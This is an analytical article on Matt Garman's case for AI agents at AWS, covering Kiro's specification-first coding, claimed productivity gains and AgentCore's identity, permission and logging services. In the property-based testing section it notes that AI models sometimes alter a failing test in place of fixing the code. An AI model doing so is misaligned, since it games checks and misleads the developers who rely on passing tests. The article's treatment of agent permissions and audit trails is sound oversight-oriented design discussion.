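# Matt Garman's 2025 case for AI agents: AgentCore, Kiro and enterprise control

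## What Garman claimed about AI agents, and why

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, rents servers, storage, databases and other computing services to companies so they don't have to buy and run their own machines. It is the largest cloud provider and Amazon's most profitable segment, with revenue of $128.7 billion and an operating profit of $45.6 billion in 2025, according to *AWS CEO Matt Garman sees huge business opportunity for Amazon* (Oreskovic, 2026). Matt Garman became chief executive of AWS in mid-2024. He joined Amazon as an intern in 2005, before AWS launched, and later became one of the first product managers of EC2, AWS's server rental service, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*.

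In 2025 Garman argued that AI agents would be the next large change in computing. An AI agent is software in which a language model pursues a goal over several steps, with limited human direction, by choosing and using tools, which are any programs, databases or web services it can call. AWS already sold access to language models from several companies through Amazon Bedrock, and agents gave Bedrock customers a new reason to use the service.

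Garman's example is an insurance claim. "It's not just 'summarize what happened,' but 'go process my insurance claims,'" he told the podcast *Acquired* in an interview that Amazon wrote up after its December 2025 conference. A text generator can summarise the claim or draft a reply to the policyholder, and an employee does the rest. In Amazon's version of the example, an agent checks the claim against the policy terms, compares it with medical records, calculates the payment, passes unusual cases to a person and completes the approved claims. Nearly every step needs a tool, and several involve private data or money.

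### July 2025

Garman's public case for AI agents dates from about a week in July 2025. On 9, 11 and 13 July, the technology publisher SiliconANGLE ran articles on his conversations with theCUBE, its video studio. On 14 July AWS released a preview of Kiro, a coding tool that turns a request into a written specification before writing code. Two days later it released a preview of Bedrock AgentCore, a set of services for running, connecting, identifying and monitoring agents. SiliconANGLE's *AWS debuts Bedrock AgentCore to move AI agents from pilot to production* (2025) covered the release the same day.

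*AWS Makes a Big AI Agent Launch* (Mitchell, 2025) reported that Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice-president for agentic AI, presented AgentCore in his keynote at the company's New York summit. Some of the best-known lines of that week are also his, not Garman's. He called agents "a tectonic change", according to Amazon's account of the keynote, and told Fortune that executives who failed to experiment risked missing a moment as pivotal as the creation of the internet.

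In AWS's *Enabling customers to deliver production-ready AI agents at scale*, posted on the day of the keynote, Sivasubramanian wrote that Garman had "shared a vision" of a shift as transformative as the arrival of the internet. This was a colleague's paraphrase, but Garman made the comparison in his own words in December 2025. In the July interviews, he made a more modest comparison. He argued in SiliconANGLE's *Amazon Web Services CEO Matt Garman bets on an agentic future* (2025) that agents would have a far greater impact than software-as-a-service, the rented business software that made Salesforce and Workday large companies.

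### Tasks instead of text

Garman's reasoning is scattered over interviews and speeches, and he did not lay it out as a formal argument. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Agents complete tasks, where earlier generative tools only produced text.
2. A completed task is worth far more to a company than a text.
3. Companies will hand over tasks only on secure and dependable infrastructure.
4. AWS is well placed to supply that infrastructure.

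In July 2025, claims that agents could complete tasks were mostly forecasts. The day after the keynote, Del Rey (2025) noted in *Amazon’s AWS has joined the AI agent craze* that few corporations were using agents on a very large scale, which left buyers with few examples to follow. AWS's own list of early AgentCore customers supports this, since Sivasubramanian described Itaú Unibanco, Box, Epsilon and two others as "already experimenting" with the service. In an interview with Forward Future later that year, Garman acknowledged that many agents in use still had a person in the loop. According to IT Pro's *AWS CEO Matt Garman says AI agents are going to have*, the research firm Gartner found in 2025 that most of the "agent" products it reviewed were repackaged chatbots and older automation software, a practice it called agent washing.

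The best available measure of change since then is the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge their work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

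On this evidence, Garman was early and right about the direction. In thirteen months, the share of freelance projects that an agent could finish to a professional standard rose from almost none to four in ten. The index is an imperfect guide to the insurance office, though. Claims are more repetitive than freelance projects, which should help an agent, but handling them requires access to medical records and the power to pay out money, and the index does not test whether an agent stays within its permissions.

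### The 20% and the 200%

Garman put a number on how much more a completed task is worth. "If generative AI delivered 20% efficiency gains, agents could deliver 200%," he told theCUBE, adding that when a developer ships three times faster, "the extra compute is a rounding error."

With a 200% gain from agents, a team produces 2.5 times as much as it would with a 20% gain from older tools, even though the first percentage is ten times the second. A team that finishes ten features a month would finish twelve with the older tools and thirty with agents. A feature that used to take twelve days would take ten with the older tools and four with agents.

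Garman's "rounding error" remark about compute makes sense if output really triples. An employer who gets three times the output from one employee comes out ahead until the compute costs as much as two more salaries. If output rises by only 20%, the break-even point is a fifth of one salary, and the cost of compute matters a good deal. Garman had acknowledged the expense in SiliconANGLE's *Inside AWS’ enterprise infrastructure playbook* (2025), published four days before the remark. He said there that agents "eat tokens for breakfast, lunch and dinner" (tokens are the fragments of text that models process and customers pay for) and that customers do not have unlimited budgets.

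Garman's evidence for the 200% figure was hearsay. In the same article he said that he sometimes heard developers report gains of "two, three, four X" with Amazon's tools. The figure may come from the middle of that range, since tripling is a 200% increase. These are developers' own impressions, with no comparison group and no account of what they were counting. AWS has since published a higher number, a median gain of 4.5 times, in *Agentic AI that moves as fast as you do*, but it comes from a favourable selection of Amazon teams that had redesigned their work around agents.

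Garman also did not show in July that gains in software would carry over to work that is harder to check. A developer can run tests on an agent's code within minutes, but a wrongly settled insurance claim may come to light only when the policyholder complains, or never.

The 20% efficiency gain is no better supported. The article that carried Garman's figures also cited a 2024 McKinsey survey of more than 100 health care and life sciences executives. All of them had run pilots of generative AI, and 5% said it gave them a consistent financial advantage. A company can save staff time without any effect on profit, so the survey does not refute the 20% figure. But in December 2025 Garman told customers that many of them "haven't yet seen the returns that match up to the promise of AI". He took this as a point in favour of agents, since text alone had produced such poor returns, but it could equally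 be a reason to discount the next forecast.

A rough calculation shows what a 200% gain would require. Suppose that a job costs $100 to do by hand, checking an agent's attempt costs $10, the agent itself is free, and an employee redoes every failed job from scratch. At the 2.5% success rate of October 2025, the average job costs $107.50, more than doing it by hand. At 41.3% it costs $68.70, so the same budget buys about 46% more work. To triple output, the average cost must fall to $33.33, which takes a success rate of about 77%. These assumptions are crude, since employees can often repair a failed attempt, which favours the agent, and checking can cost far more than a tenth of the job. Under them, though, the 46% gain from the best model of late 2026 falls between Garman's two figures, nearer the lower one.

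### Infrastructure or people

Garman said adoption was slow because companies lacked the means to run agents safely. He told Forward Future that the model is critical, but that an agent also needs memory, workflows and audit logs. After a year of conversations with technology chiefs at large companies, John Furrier of theCUBE described similar obstacles in SiliconANGLE's *AWS CEO Matt Garman declares a new era* (2025), including governance, identity, security and data quality.

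Dave Nicholson, an adviser at the research firm The Futurum Group, gave a different explanation in July 2025. He told Del Rey that businesses wanted someone to tell them what to do with agents and how to do it, but too few people could. "Humans are the bottleneck," he said. If he was right, better infrastructure would increase adoption only a little. Mark Beccue of the research firm Omdia added that AWS had "disjointed messaging". The company was pitching agents largely to software developers, while executives held the budgets.

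Later evidence, some of it from AWS, gives Nicholson a good deal of support. In its 2026 marketing for agents, AWS concedes that few organisations have deployed them at production scale, although AgentCore had been available for some time by then. It also attributes the gains inside Amazon to how teams work with the tool, and explicitly not to the tool itself, which is close to Nicholson's point.

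Garman's own version of the premise has also become more modest and more plausible. *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) reports that in December 2026 he told the audience at re:Invent, the annual AWS conference in Las Vegas, that companies which cannot trust agents to behave as expected will use them only for small tasks. So poor security limits what agents get to do in a company but does not keep them out. This limit matters because the whole argument depends on agents doing large and valuable tasks.

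### A late start, by design

In July 2025, the obvious objection to relying on AWS for secure infrastructure was that it had been slow. Garman conceded this to Fortune, saying AWS had lacked "some of the whiz-bangy things" that a company could release in a hurry (Brady, 2025, *Amazon Web Services CEO Matt Garman talks about why the company lagged*). He attributed this to strategy, saying AWS had asked how customers could build AI into their businesses without risking security or operational excellence, instead of trying to be first with a product.

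The explanation is coherent but hard to test, because a company that had been caught unprepared would have good reason to give the same one. It would be better supported if AWS's foundation had been ready when agents arrived. AWS had Bedrock, but AgentCore was still in preview in July 2025, by which time Salesforce, Google and OpenAI had announced agent products for companies. More than a year later, Hof (2026) wrote in *AWS reinvents the cloud for its newest customers* that people had seen Amazon as falling behind in generative AI, "sometimes correctly", and that it was now trying to catch up.

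Garman argued in favour of AWS by pointing to its breadth. In December 2025 he said that "only AWS is building across every layer" of chips, software, networking and data centres (quoted in BizTech, 2025). "Only" is an overstatement, since Google and Microsoft also run clouds and design their own AI chips.

AWS's customers are a better argument for the company. Those that already run their operations on AWS have a reason to run their agents there, and Nicholson expected them to give the company "two or three strikes" before looking elsewhere. AI developers have also brought business to AWS. *AI agents become the new developers AWS must win at re:Invent* (Knight, 2026) reports that Anthropic is spending more than $110 billion on AWS. In April 2026, OpenAI's models became available to AWS customers after OpenAI and Microsoft revised an exclusive agreement. Some of this business is less independent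 than it looks, since Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by July 2025 and put $50 billion into OpenAI in 2026. Still, it shows that AWS could supply computing to AI developers despite its late start in products.

### How the forecast grew

Garman made the commercial case for agents to his staff before any of the public statements. "Agentic AI has the potential to be the next multi-billion business for AWS," he wrote in a March 2025 internal email that set up Sivasubramanian's group, according to Reuters' *Amazon's AWS forms new group focused on agentic AI* (2025). He was forecasting demand for something his company sells. AWS charges for the computing that agents use, so it earns money whether or not their work turns out to be worth having. This doesn't make the forecast wrong, and Amazon has backed it with its own money, raising capital spending from $71 billion in 2024 to $131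 billion in 2025. But spending that much gives a company a strong reason to keep predicting demand, and Garman's predictions did get larger.

At re:Invent in December 2025, Garman said that agents would have "as much impact on your business as the internet or the cloud". IT Pro used his wording in its headline. The headline of TechRadar's *The world is not slowing down* said agents would be bigger than the internet, although the article quotes him as saying "as much". He also predicted "billions of agents inside of every company". He cannot have meant this literally, because a firm with 10,000 employees and one billion agents would have 100,000 agents for each employee. He more likely meant billions across all companies.

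In an interview published the same day, Garman told Furrier that the next 80% to 90% of enterprise AI value would come from agents. This forecast is about agents' share of the value, so it could be right even if the total were small. His forecast for 2026 was also hard to prove wrong. Amazon reported that he expected agents to create value widely across companies but thought the particular uses would be a surprise.

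By April 2026 Garman had extended the claim to software in general. "Everything is going to be remade," he told Oreskovic, speaking of applications. That day AWS had unveiled Amazon Quick, a desktop assistant for office workers, along with new applications for hiring, health care and supply chains, so he was predicting the replacement of a kind of software that AWS had begun to sell. But he said other companies would build the vast majority of the new applications.

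Garman made the latest version of his case in December 2026. "Agents are customers," he said in Furrier (2026), *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift*, and "frankly the super users of the cloud today." Furrier gives data analysis as an example. A human analyst sends a query, reads the result and decides what to ask next. An agent can split the same question into hundreds or thousands of queries, run them all at once, look for gaps in the answers and send more. It also needs computing power within milliseconds. AWS has therefore started to redesign its services for agents. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight*, thinks AWS has a larger aim, to govern the work agents do as well as supply the computing for it.

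Agents are not literally "customers", since they have no budget and the companies that run them pay the bill. But the word may well be accurate as a description of who uses the cloud, and Garman told the conference that AWS saw the most growth in inference, the running of trained models. His 200% figure from July 2025 was about what a company would get out of agents, whereas "super users" is about how much computing the agents consume, and an agent can send a thousand queries and still return a poor answer.

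## Kiro: writing the specification before the code

When the podcaster Matthew Berman asked Garman where agents were already producing benefits, Garman named coding first. Forward Future published the interview, which Shibu (2025) dates to 19 August 2025, about a month after Kiro's preview.

In the same conversation, Garman criticised vibe coding, a common way of making software by prompting a model repeatedly without a written plan. He said the code often isn't what the developer wanted and that it is hard to "go back". He preferred to start from a specification, which sets out what a program must do, its design and the tasks that will build it. The developer can still prompt freely, and the tool updates the specification along the way, but the specification "remains the source of truth".

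Changing an early decision is hard because each prompt builds on code from earlier prompts. Suppose the model assumed at the third prompt that an online shop uses one currency. A developer who notices at the thirtieth prompt has to find all the code that depends on this assumption, with no record that it was made.

Deepak Singh, the AWS vice-president for developer agents, was more concerned about what happens later. He said in SiliconANGLE's *From hobby projects to enterprise apps* (2025) that five days after vibe coding an application "you've kind of forgotten why" you wrote it that way, and that three months later nobody on the team knows. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) points out that future agents cannot recover the reasons either, because the developer's intent disappears with the chat session.

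In *Kiro and the future of AI spec-driven software development*, AWS engineer Marc Brooker hopes specifications will do for whole programs what SQL, the standard language for querying databases, does for queries. Most programming languages describe how to do a task step by step, but in SQL the programmer describes the data they want and the database works out how to fetch it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because English sentences often lack the exact meaning of a SQL query. Two agents could follow the same specification faithfully and still build different programs.

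### A review form, step by step

*Introducing Kiro*, the launch post by Swaminathan and Singh, follows one feature in an online craft shop. The developer types "Add a review system for products".

Kiro first expands those six words into requirements. It writes user stories (short descriptions of what a user wants to do) for viewing, creating, filtering and rating reviews. Each story has acceptance criteria, the conditions the finished feature must meet, written in a fixed sentence pattern called the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS). A criterion for the review form might read: "WHEN a signed-in customer submits a rating from 1 to 5, THE System SHALL display the review on the product's page." Because the pattern includes what the system must do and often the event that triggers it, a vague wish such as "reviews should be easy to use" stands out.

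The developer can edit the requirements before approving them. The request did not cover whether customers may change a review later, or whether someone who never bought the product may post one. A wrong assumption about either is easiest to fix at this stage, because the developer only has to change one line of text.

Kiro then reads the shop's existing code and drafts a design, including the database layout and the interfaces that other parts of the shop will use to send and fetch reviews. It uses the design to produce a task list, ordered so that the database table comes before the form that writes to it. Each task links to a requirement and covers details such as tests, mobile layout and accessibility. The developer starts the tasks one at a time and can inspect the code changes after each.

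A specification covers one feature, while steering files hold standing instructions for the whole project, such as coding standards, testing patterns and a guide to where things are. Without these files, a developer would have to repeat the instructions in every session. Hooks are actions that start automatically after an event. One hook might update the tests when a developer saves part of the review form, and another might scan for leaked passwords before the developer submits the code. In the craft shop, a hook checks that each new component of the interface does only one job. This hook relies on a model's judgement, which can be wrong, so Swaminathan and Singh go too far when they write that it "enforces" the standard across the team.

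### Testing a rule

An ordinary unit test checks one example, such as whether the page shows an average of four stars after two customers each give a mug four stars. Whoever writes the tests has to think of the right examples, and AI models sometimes alter a failing test instead of fixing the code, as Swaminathan and Ilinca acknowledge in *Kiro is generally available*.

Their answer, which Kiro gained in November 2025, is property-based testing. A property is a statement that should hold for every input that meets certain conditions. Kiro extracts properties from the requirements and runs the code on hundreds or thousands of random inputs, looking for one that breaks the rule. A property for the review form could be:

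*For any product with at least one review, the average on its page equals the sum of its ratings divided by the number of ratings.*

Suppose the code wrongly drops the decimals from the average. The unit test with two four-star reviews still passes because their average is exactly 4. A random list such as 5, 3, 1 and 4 exposes the fault because the page shows 3 instead of 3.25. The testing tool then "shrinks" the failing input to a simpler one, perhaps a one-star and a two-star review, which makes the cause easier to see.

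Random tests usually find common faults but often miss rare ones. If a fault affects a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* independent random tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 500 tests, the chance of missing a fault is less than 1% if it affects one input in 100, but about 95% if it affects one in 10,000. Swaminathan and Ilinca write that such tests "are not verification or proof". In a later marketing piece for Kiro, *Frontier engineering teams don’t just adopt AI tools*, AWS promises software that is "correct by design", which the method cannot deliver.

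A more serious limit is that the tests come from the specification. Suppose the shop's owner wanted reviews only from people who had bought the product, but the approved requirement lets any signed-in customer post one. A competitor could open an account and leave one-star reviews, and every test would still pass, no matter how many were generated from that requirement.

Brooker had a mild version of this problem when he used Kiro to build the puzzle game Towers of Hanoi. His "Auto Solve" button started a new game instead of solving the one in progress, because the requirements did not cover that case. He found the problem by playing the game, much as a vibe coder would have. The specification helped afterwards, when he added two lines to the requirements and Kiro changed the code to match and kept the rule on file for later work.

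AWS has since tried to deal with rare faults through automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to prove that a system obeys stated rules. *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools* (Wheatley, 2026) describes Project C2, which AWS announced on 30 November 2026. C2 pairs language models with proof tools such as Lean, tries to prove that code works in every case, and writes a test to confirm any bug it finds. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *AWS连甩AI开发新品* (2026) that AWS used C2 to find nearly 800 reproducible bugs in 22 open-source databases and storage systems in one month. But C2 infers a program's purpose from its code and documentation, so a proof would not help the craft shop's owner if the documentation had the wrong rule about who may post.

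### The cost of writing it down

Developers have long objected that specifications take too long. For a change of a few lines, writing a requirements document, a design and a task list can be more work than the change itself. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* notes that this extra work kept the approach out of most projects, but may no longer be an obstacle now that an agent can draft a specification in minutes. Someone still has to read the draft to catch wrong assumptions. The same study found specification files in more than 73,000 public code repositories on GitHub, almost all from 2025 or later. GitHub and Fission AI offer rival tools, so the idea has spread well beyond AWS. The study leaves open whether the new specifications avoid the problems of the old ones.

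All Things Distributed's *A return to two-pizza culture* (2026) reports a more awkward objection from Clare Liguori, who led Kiro's development. She argues that when a prototype takes days instead of months, it makes more sense to build one before writing anything. Brooker's game supports her, since he only discovered what he wanted from the button when he pressed it.

AWS has partly conceded the point. GeekWire reported in November 2025 that Kiro has a "vibe mode" for quick prototypes as well as its "spec mode". Developers can also now treat some tasks in a specification as optional. In *One year of Kiro*, Singh credits users' feedback for making specifications more flexible. He also quotes a participant in a student hackathon who found the approach "natural rather than bureaucratic" and said that the specification had worked well when the plan changed.

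For larger projects, AWS replies that teams "slow down to speed up", with the first two weeks tending to feel slower and later weeks much faster. This is plausible if the specification stays accurate. Swaminathan and Singh wrote that Kiro's specifications "stay synced" with the code, but they describe a developer either asking Kiro to update the specification or editing it by hand. If the developer forgets, the next agent will rely on an outdated specification.

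### From an editor to a crew of agents

Kiro began as a code editor. More than 100,000 developers tried the preview within five days, according to Singh, and over 250,000 used it in the first three months. At general availability in November 2025, AWS added a command-line version and central controls for companies. Amazon made Kiro its official internal development tool later that month.

On 2 December 2025 Garman announced the Kiro autonomous agent in a keynote that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. His example was upgrading a software library that 15 services use. With the original Kiro, a developer would open each service in turn, explain the job again and check the result. The new agent finds every place that uses the library, makes the changes, runs the tests and submits 15 pull requests, which are proposed changes for a person to review. AWS designed it to work for hours or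 days and to retain feedback, so a correction to the first pull request carries over to the other 14.

Kiro Crew followed in August 2026. It runs several specialist agents day and night, including on scheduled jobs, and reuses a project's existing steering files, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro Crew, an autonomous agentic orchestrator for 24/7 code development* (2026). At re:Invent in late November, AWS added shared crews, in which agents can learn from one another's mistakes. Agents that work longer without a person watching can build more code on a bad instruction, which strengthens the case for checking the specification first.

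### How much faster?

Garman's claims about speed have grown sharply. In July 2025 he relayed developers' reports of gains of two to four times. In December he told CRN, in *AWS Trainium3 AI Is ‘The Best Inference Platform In The World’* (2025), that the aim was to help a small team produce five or ten times as much. By February 2026 he described "10x improvement or more, sometimes 100x" in teams that planned around AI from the start. Some of these teams had almost a mandate to write no code by hand.

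The February figures come from Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026), a machine-written report of a Cisco event. Cisco's *Newsroom post-event recap* confirms his point about planning around AI from the start. Garman did not explain how the gains were measured. He said they were smaller on large, old systems such as S3, AWS's storage service, and predicted that AWS would solve this within six to nine months.

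His best-known example is a rebuild of the software that runs models in Bedrock. In the December keynote, he said the team had expected to need 30 developers for 18 months, but six people finished in 76 days with Kiro. AWS's results page and Liguori's 2026 conference talk also give 76 days. At face value, these figures mean the project took about 15 developer-months instead of the expected 540, a 36-fold reduction.

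The comparison is less certain than the number of days because nobody did the work the old way. The baseline is an estimate, and AWS has given several. Kiro's results page gives an estimate of 30 developers for 12 to 18 months, while ITPro's *While the engineers slept, the agents kept building* quotes AWS's UK chief, Alison Kay, as saying 40 engineers for 12 months. According to AI Engineer's account of Liguori's talk, the original estimate also included moving customers and models to the new system, whereas the six engineers only built it.

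AWS claims a gain of "up to 20x" for the project, which matches the rise in commits, or saved batches of changes, from 2 to 40 a week for each developer. Garman told Berman that counting lines of AI-written code was "a silly metric". Commit counts have the same weakness, because a developer can split the same work into more commits.

In another AWS example, the size of the gain depends on the measure. A team at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, used Kiro on a ten-year-old payments system, and AWS reports a gain of about six times. The team made 556 commits against a usual 96, a ratio of 5.8. But AWS also says that a 90-week estimate fell to 24 weeks, a gain of 3.75 times, and attributes the result to three factors of 1.5 each, which multiply to about 3.4. A gain of three to four times on old code is impressive but well short of ten.

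The broadest figures come from Amazon's retail business. AWS advertises a median gain of 4.5 times there, which covers only teams that had reorganised their work around AI. According to 智东西, Brooker said on 30 November 2026 that retail developers who added AI tools but kept their old habits became 10% to 30% more productive, while teams that reorganised their work released code four times as often at the median. Release frequency does not measure the value of the releases.

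A result from outside Amazon is close to Brooker's lower range. Intellias' *Inside Enterprise FinTech* reports a 15.6% rise in engineering speed after six teams at a financial software company moved fully to Kiro and to writing specifications first. Intellias ran the rollout and had an incentive to report a large gain, so the modest figure is fairly credible. The result suggests that specifications alone do not produce the multiples that AWS advertises. Reorganisation may produce them, although the teams that chose to reorganise may have been those with the most to gain.

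A randomised trial can separate these explanations, and the research group METR (2026) has twice tried to run one. In the first trial, published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked through 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each. They took about 20% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The trial used tools from before Kiro and is now a poor guide to what AI can do, but it is still a good reason to distrust developers' impressions of their own speed.

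The second trial, which began in August 2025, ran into trouble because many developers refused to work without AI. Ten developers from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, and 47 new ones were about 4% faster. METR considers the data unreliable and the estimates probably too low, since the people who benefited most were the most likely to stay away. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR as saying that it thinks AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026, but that it has "only very weak evidence" for how much.

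The group then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. At the median, they reported working three times as fast but increasing the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. These figures are again impressions, but the gap between them is a problem for Garman's forecast, because a company profits from the value of the work, and some of what AI makes quick to build was not worth building before.

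### What is left for the developer

Garman told Berman that within two or three years developers might no longer write Java code themselves. Instead, they would break problems into parts, coordinate agents, review the results and decide when something was "not quite right". Much of this has already happened at AWS, where engineers on the teams Liguori described write perhaps 1% or 2% of their code by hand. Kathy Kam, an AWS engineering director, says in *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) that agents shift attention to planning and design at the start of a project.

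Garman also predicted that companies would need more developers, since each one would be worth more. He called replacing junior staff with AI the "dumbest thing I've ever heard", because they are the cheapest employees, the most eager users of AI tools and the people who will become senior engineers. Fortune (2025) reported in December that he stood by this. He also argued that starting from a specification teaches juniors good practice.

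But in his favourite example, six people did a job that was supposed to need thirty. The other 24 keep their jobs only if the company has other software for them to build. Garman thinks it will, and told CRN that a typical team has perhaps 100 ideas it has never got to. But if each developer produces three times as much, a company must want three times as much software to keep the same number busy, and more to hire another.

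## AgentCore: where agents run, whose authority they use and what is recorded

Kiro can help a developer write an agent, but the company still needs a place to run it, along with the memory and audit logs that Garman listed. Danilo Poccia of AWS wrote in *Introducing Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2025) that developers were spending months building these parts themselves.

Poccia's example is a prototype customer support assistant that reads a customer's email, looks up their orders and drafts a reply. Its tools are fake, so it recognises only one email address and always finds the same order. Running it on AgentCore takes only three extra lines of code, but most of his post is about the later stage when the assistant has to work with real customer records.

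The July 2025 preview had seven services, which customers can use together or separately. Runtime runs the agent, Memory stores what it may need later, Identity manages its credentials, and Gateway connects it to tools. Browser lets the agent use websites, and Code Interpreter runs code the agent writes. Observability records the agent's activity.

### One request, from sign-in to log

Poccia's assistant only looks things up and writes drafts, so a person can catch its mistakes before they matter. Suppose instead that Maria, a support employee, asks an agent to find a customer's order and change the delivery address. If the agent enters the wrong address, the parcel can go to the wrong house.

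Maria signs in through her company's identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID, and receives an access token. This is a digital credential that lets a program use a service for a limited time and purpose. The support app sends her request and the token to Runtime. In an example on its security blog, AWS explains that Runtime checks the token, then uses Identity to issue another that ties the user's identity to the agent's.

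Runtime gives Maria's session its own microVM, a small virtual machine with separate memory and files. A colleague using the same agent at the same time gets a different one, so customer details from Maria's session should not turn up in the colleague's. In *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now available in preview* (2025), AWS promised "complete session isolation" and sessions of up to eight hours. An address change takes seconds, but some office work takes much longer. Garman told Forward Future that for a payroll agent, accuracy can matter more than speed.

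A new session starts blank, so anything from earlier conversations has to come from Memory. Short-term memory stores the turns of a conversation, including the agent's tool calls, labelled by user and session. Long-term memory extracts facts, preferences and summaries that later sessions can search. If Maria said last week that a customer prefers evening deliveries, the agent can find this today.

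The model then chooses a tool. Gateway gives the agent access to the company's systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An MCP server supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. One tool might find an order from an email address, and another might update an order, given its number and a new address. The model writes a call with the tool's name and inputs, and Gateway translates it into the form the order system expects and returns the result.

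A common standard such as MCP saves work by reducing the number of connectors. Ten agents that connect directly to 20 systems could need 200 connectors, one for each pair. With MCP, each agent and each system needs only one, for a total of 30. Gateway can also search a long list of tools for those that suit the task.

The order system requires a credential to change the address. The first time the agent needs access, Maria consents, and Identity stores the resulting access token in a vault. The agent can reuse the token until it expires, when Maria has to approve access again. She never has to give the agent her password.

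This request may not need the other two tools, Browser and Code Interpreter. But if the courier has only a website, with no interface for programs, the agent can use Browser to fill in the form. If the new address changes the delivery charge, the agent can calculate the difference in Code Interpreter, which is more reliable than having the model estimate it.

Observability records the whole job as a trace, with a smaller record, called a span, for each step. Maria's trace might include a memory search, several calls to the model, the order lookup and the address change, with the time each took and any errors. If the customer complains a month later, the company can look up which tool the agent called and when.

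That depends on how the company has set up its logs. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, customers have to enable logging for Memory and Gateway, which has taken one click since March 2026. Teleport, a security company, says that by default Gateway does not pass the requester's identity to the tools behind it, so a tool's own log would show that the agent changed the address but not that Maria asked for it. Teleport sells a remedy for this, but AWS's later additions to Identity deal with much the same problem.

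### Maria's access and the agent's

A company has to establish which agent is acting, on whose behalf, and what it is allowed to do. These are easy to confuse because a person's login usually establishes all three.

The simplest way to connect the agent is to let it log in as Maria. But she may be able to read every customer's record, issue refunds and export the customer list, while this request needs only one order and one address. If the agent goes wrong, it can do anything she can, and its actions will be logged as hers.

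Another shortcut is to give the agent its own account with enough access to serve every employee. The log then correctly records the agent's actions under its own account, but a trainee could ask the agent for records that the trainee's own account cannot open. If the company reduces the agent's access to the trainee's level, the agent becomes much less useful to Maria.

Delegated access avoids both problems. The agent has its own identity and, for each request, receives an access token that names both it and the user. Ideally, it can do only what three sets of permissions have in common:

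*allowed actions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ scope of the access token*

Maria is allowed to issue refunds, but the agent cannot issue one for her unless the company has also given the agent permission. The trainee cannot use the agent to open restricted records, because the trainee does not have permission to open them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the same problem in a joint interview with Garman in April 2026. He asked Stratechery whether an agent should use an employee's account or have a separate one, and suggested it might use the employee's account with a note that it was an agent. "We don't even have a primitive to think about that," he said. RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, already allowed an access token to name both a user and a program acting for them.

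AWS added this kind of exchange to AgentCore on 30 April (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange*, 2026). AgentCore Identity exchanges Maria's access token for a narrower one that carries both identities and works only with the order system. She no longer has to consent separately for each system. This is convenient, but a consent prompt also shows an employee what the agent is about to access. Without it, the company relies more on the administrator who decides how narrow the new token should be.

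In December 2026 AWS announced IAM for Agents, named after Identity and Access Management, the AWS system that controls who may do what in a customer's account. According to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*, every agent and sub-agent will get a verifiable identity with its own credentials. If the support agent handed the address change to a sub-agent and the two shared an identity, the log could not show which of them made a mistake. CBINEWS's *当 Agent 成为云端“头号客户”， AWS全栈向智能体原生涅槃* (2026) reports that the service writes each agent's actions to CloudTrail, AWS's audit log.

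AWS says it aims to give each agent "no more access than the person it's working for". This limit would stop the trainee from reaching restricted records, but an agent working for a senior administrator could stay within it and still have far more access than its task requires. KBY Technologies notes that AWS had not yet explained how the new identities would fit with customers' existing roles, and that an agent with a broad role can do everything the role allows, whatever identity it has.

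Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS, gave a better rule at re:Invent. "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions," she said, as Albertson reported. A company that follows this rule still has to choose the permissions well for every agent it runs.

### When the controls work and the update is wrong

Suppose the customer has two open orders and the agent changes the address on the wrong one. The microVM has kept Maria's session separate and the log is complete, but nothing blocks the change because the access token is valid for the order system, which includes both orders.

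Isolation and narrow access limit how far a mistake can spread, but they do not help the agent choose the right order. In its security advice, AWS writes that companies "must assume an agent can do anything within its granted entitlements" and should design their controls accordingly.

Logs help after the event. In April 2026 AWS cut the delay before a complete trace appears to under ten seconds. That is quick enough for most investigations, but an agent that updates five records a second could change nearly 50 in that time. The trace also does not show whether an address is wrong, so someone has to compare the change with what the customer asked for.

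Some of AgentCore's newer features deliberately let information pass between sessions. Agents can share a memory store, and since May 2026 they have also been able to work on the same files. This helps when one agent continues another's job, but a mistake left in the shared files after a session ends can mislead the next agent.

Garman told Stratechery that customers like the promise of agents but fear a "company-ending event". He called this a solvable problem, since a company can run an agent inside a private network and control what it reaches. That is a good answer to the fear of one huge disaster, but a weaker one to many small errors that each stay within the rules. AWS has other controls for those, including Policy, Evaluations and, since December 2026, Greenlight.

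### From seven services to thirteen

AgentCore left preview on 13 October 2025 and was available in nine AWS regions, up from four in July. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2025) says all the services could by then work with a customer's private network. Many companies would need this before connecting an agent to an order system kept off the public internet. Gateway could also connect to a company's existing MCP servers, and Runtime gained support for Agent2Agent, a protocol that agents use to communicate with one another.

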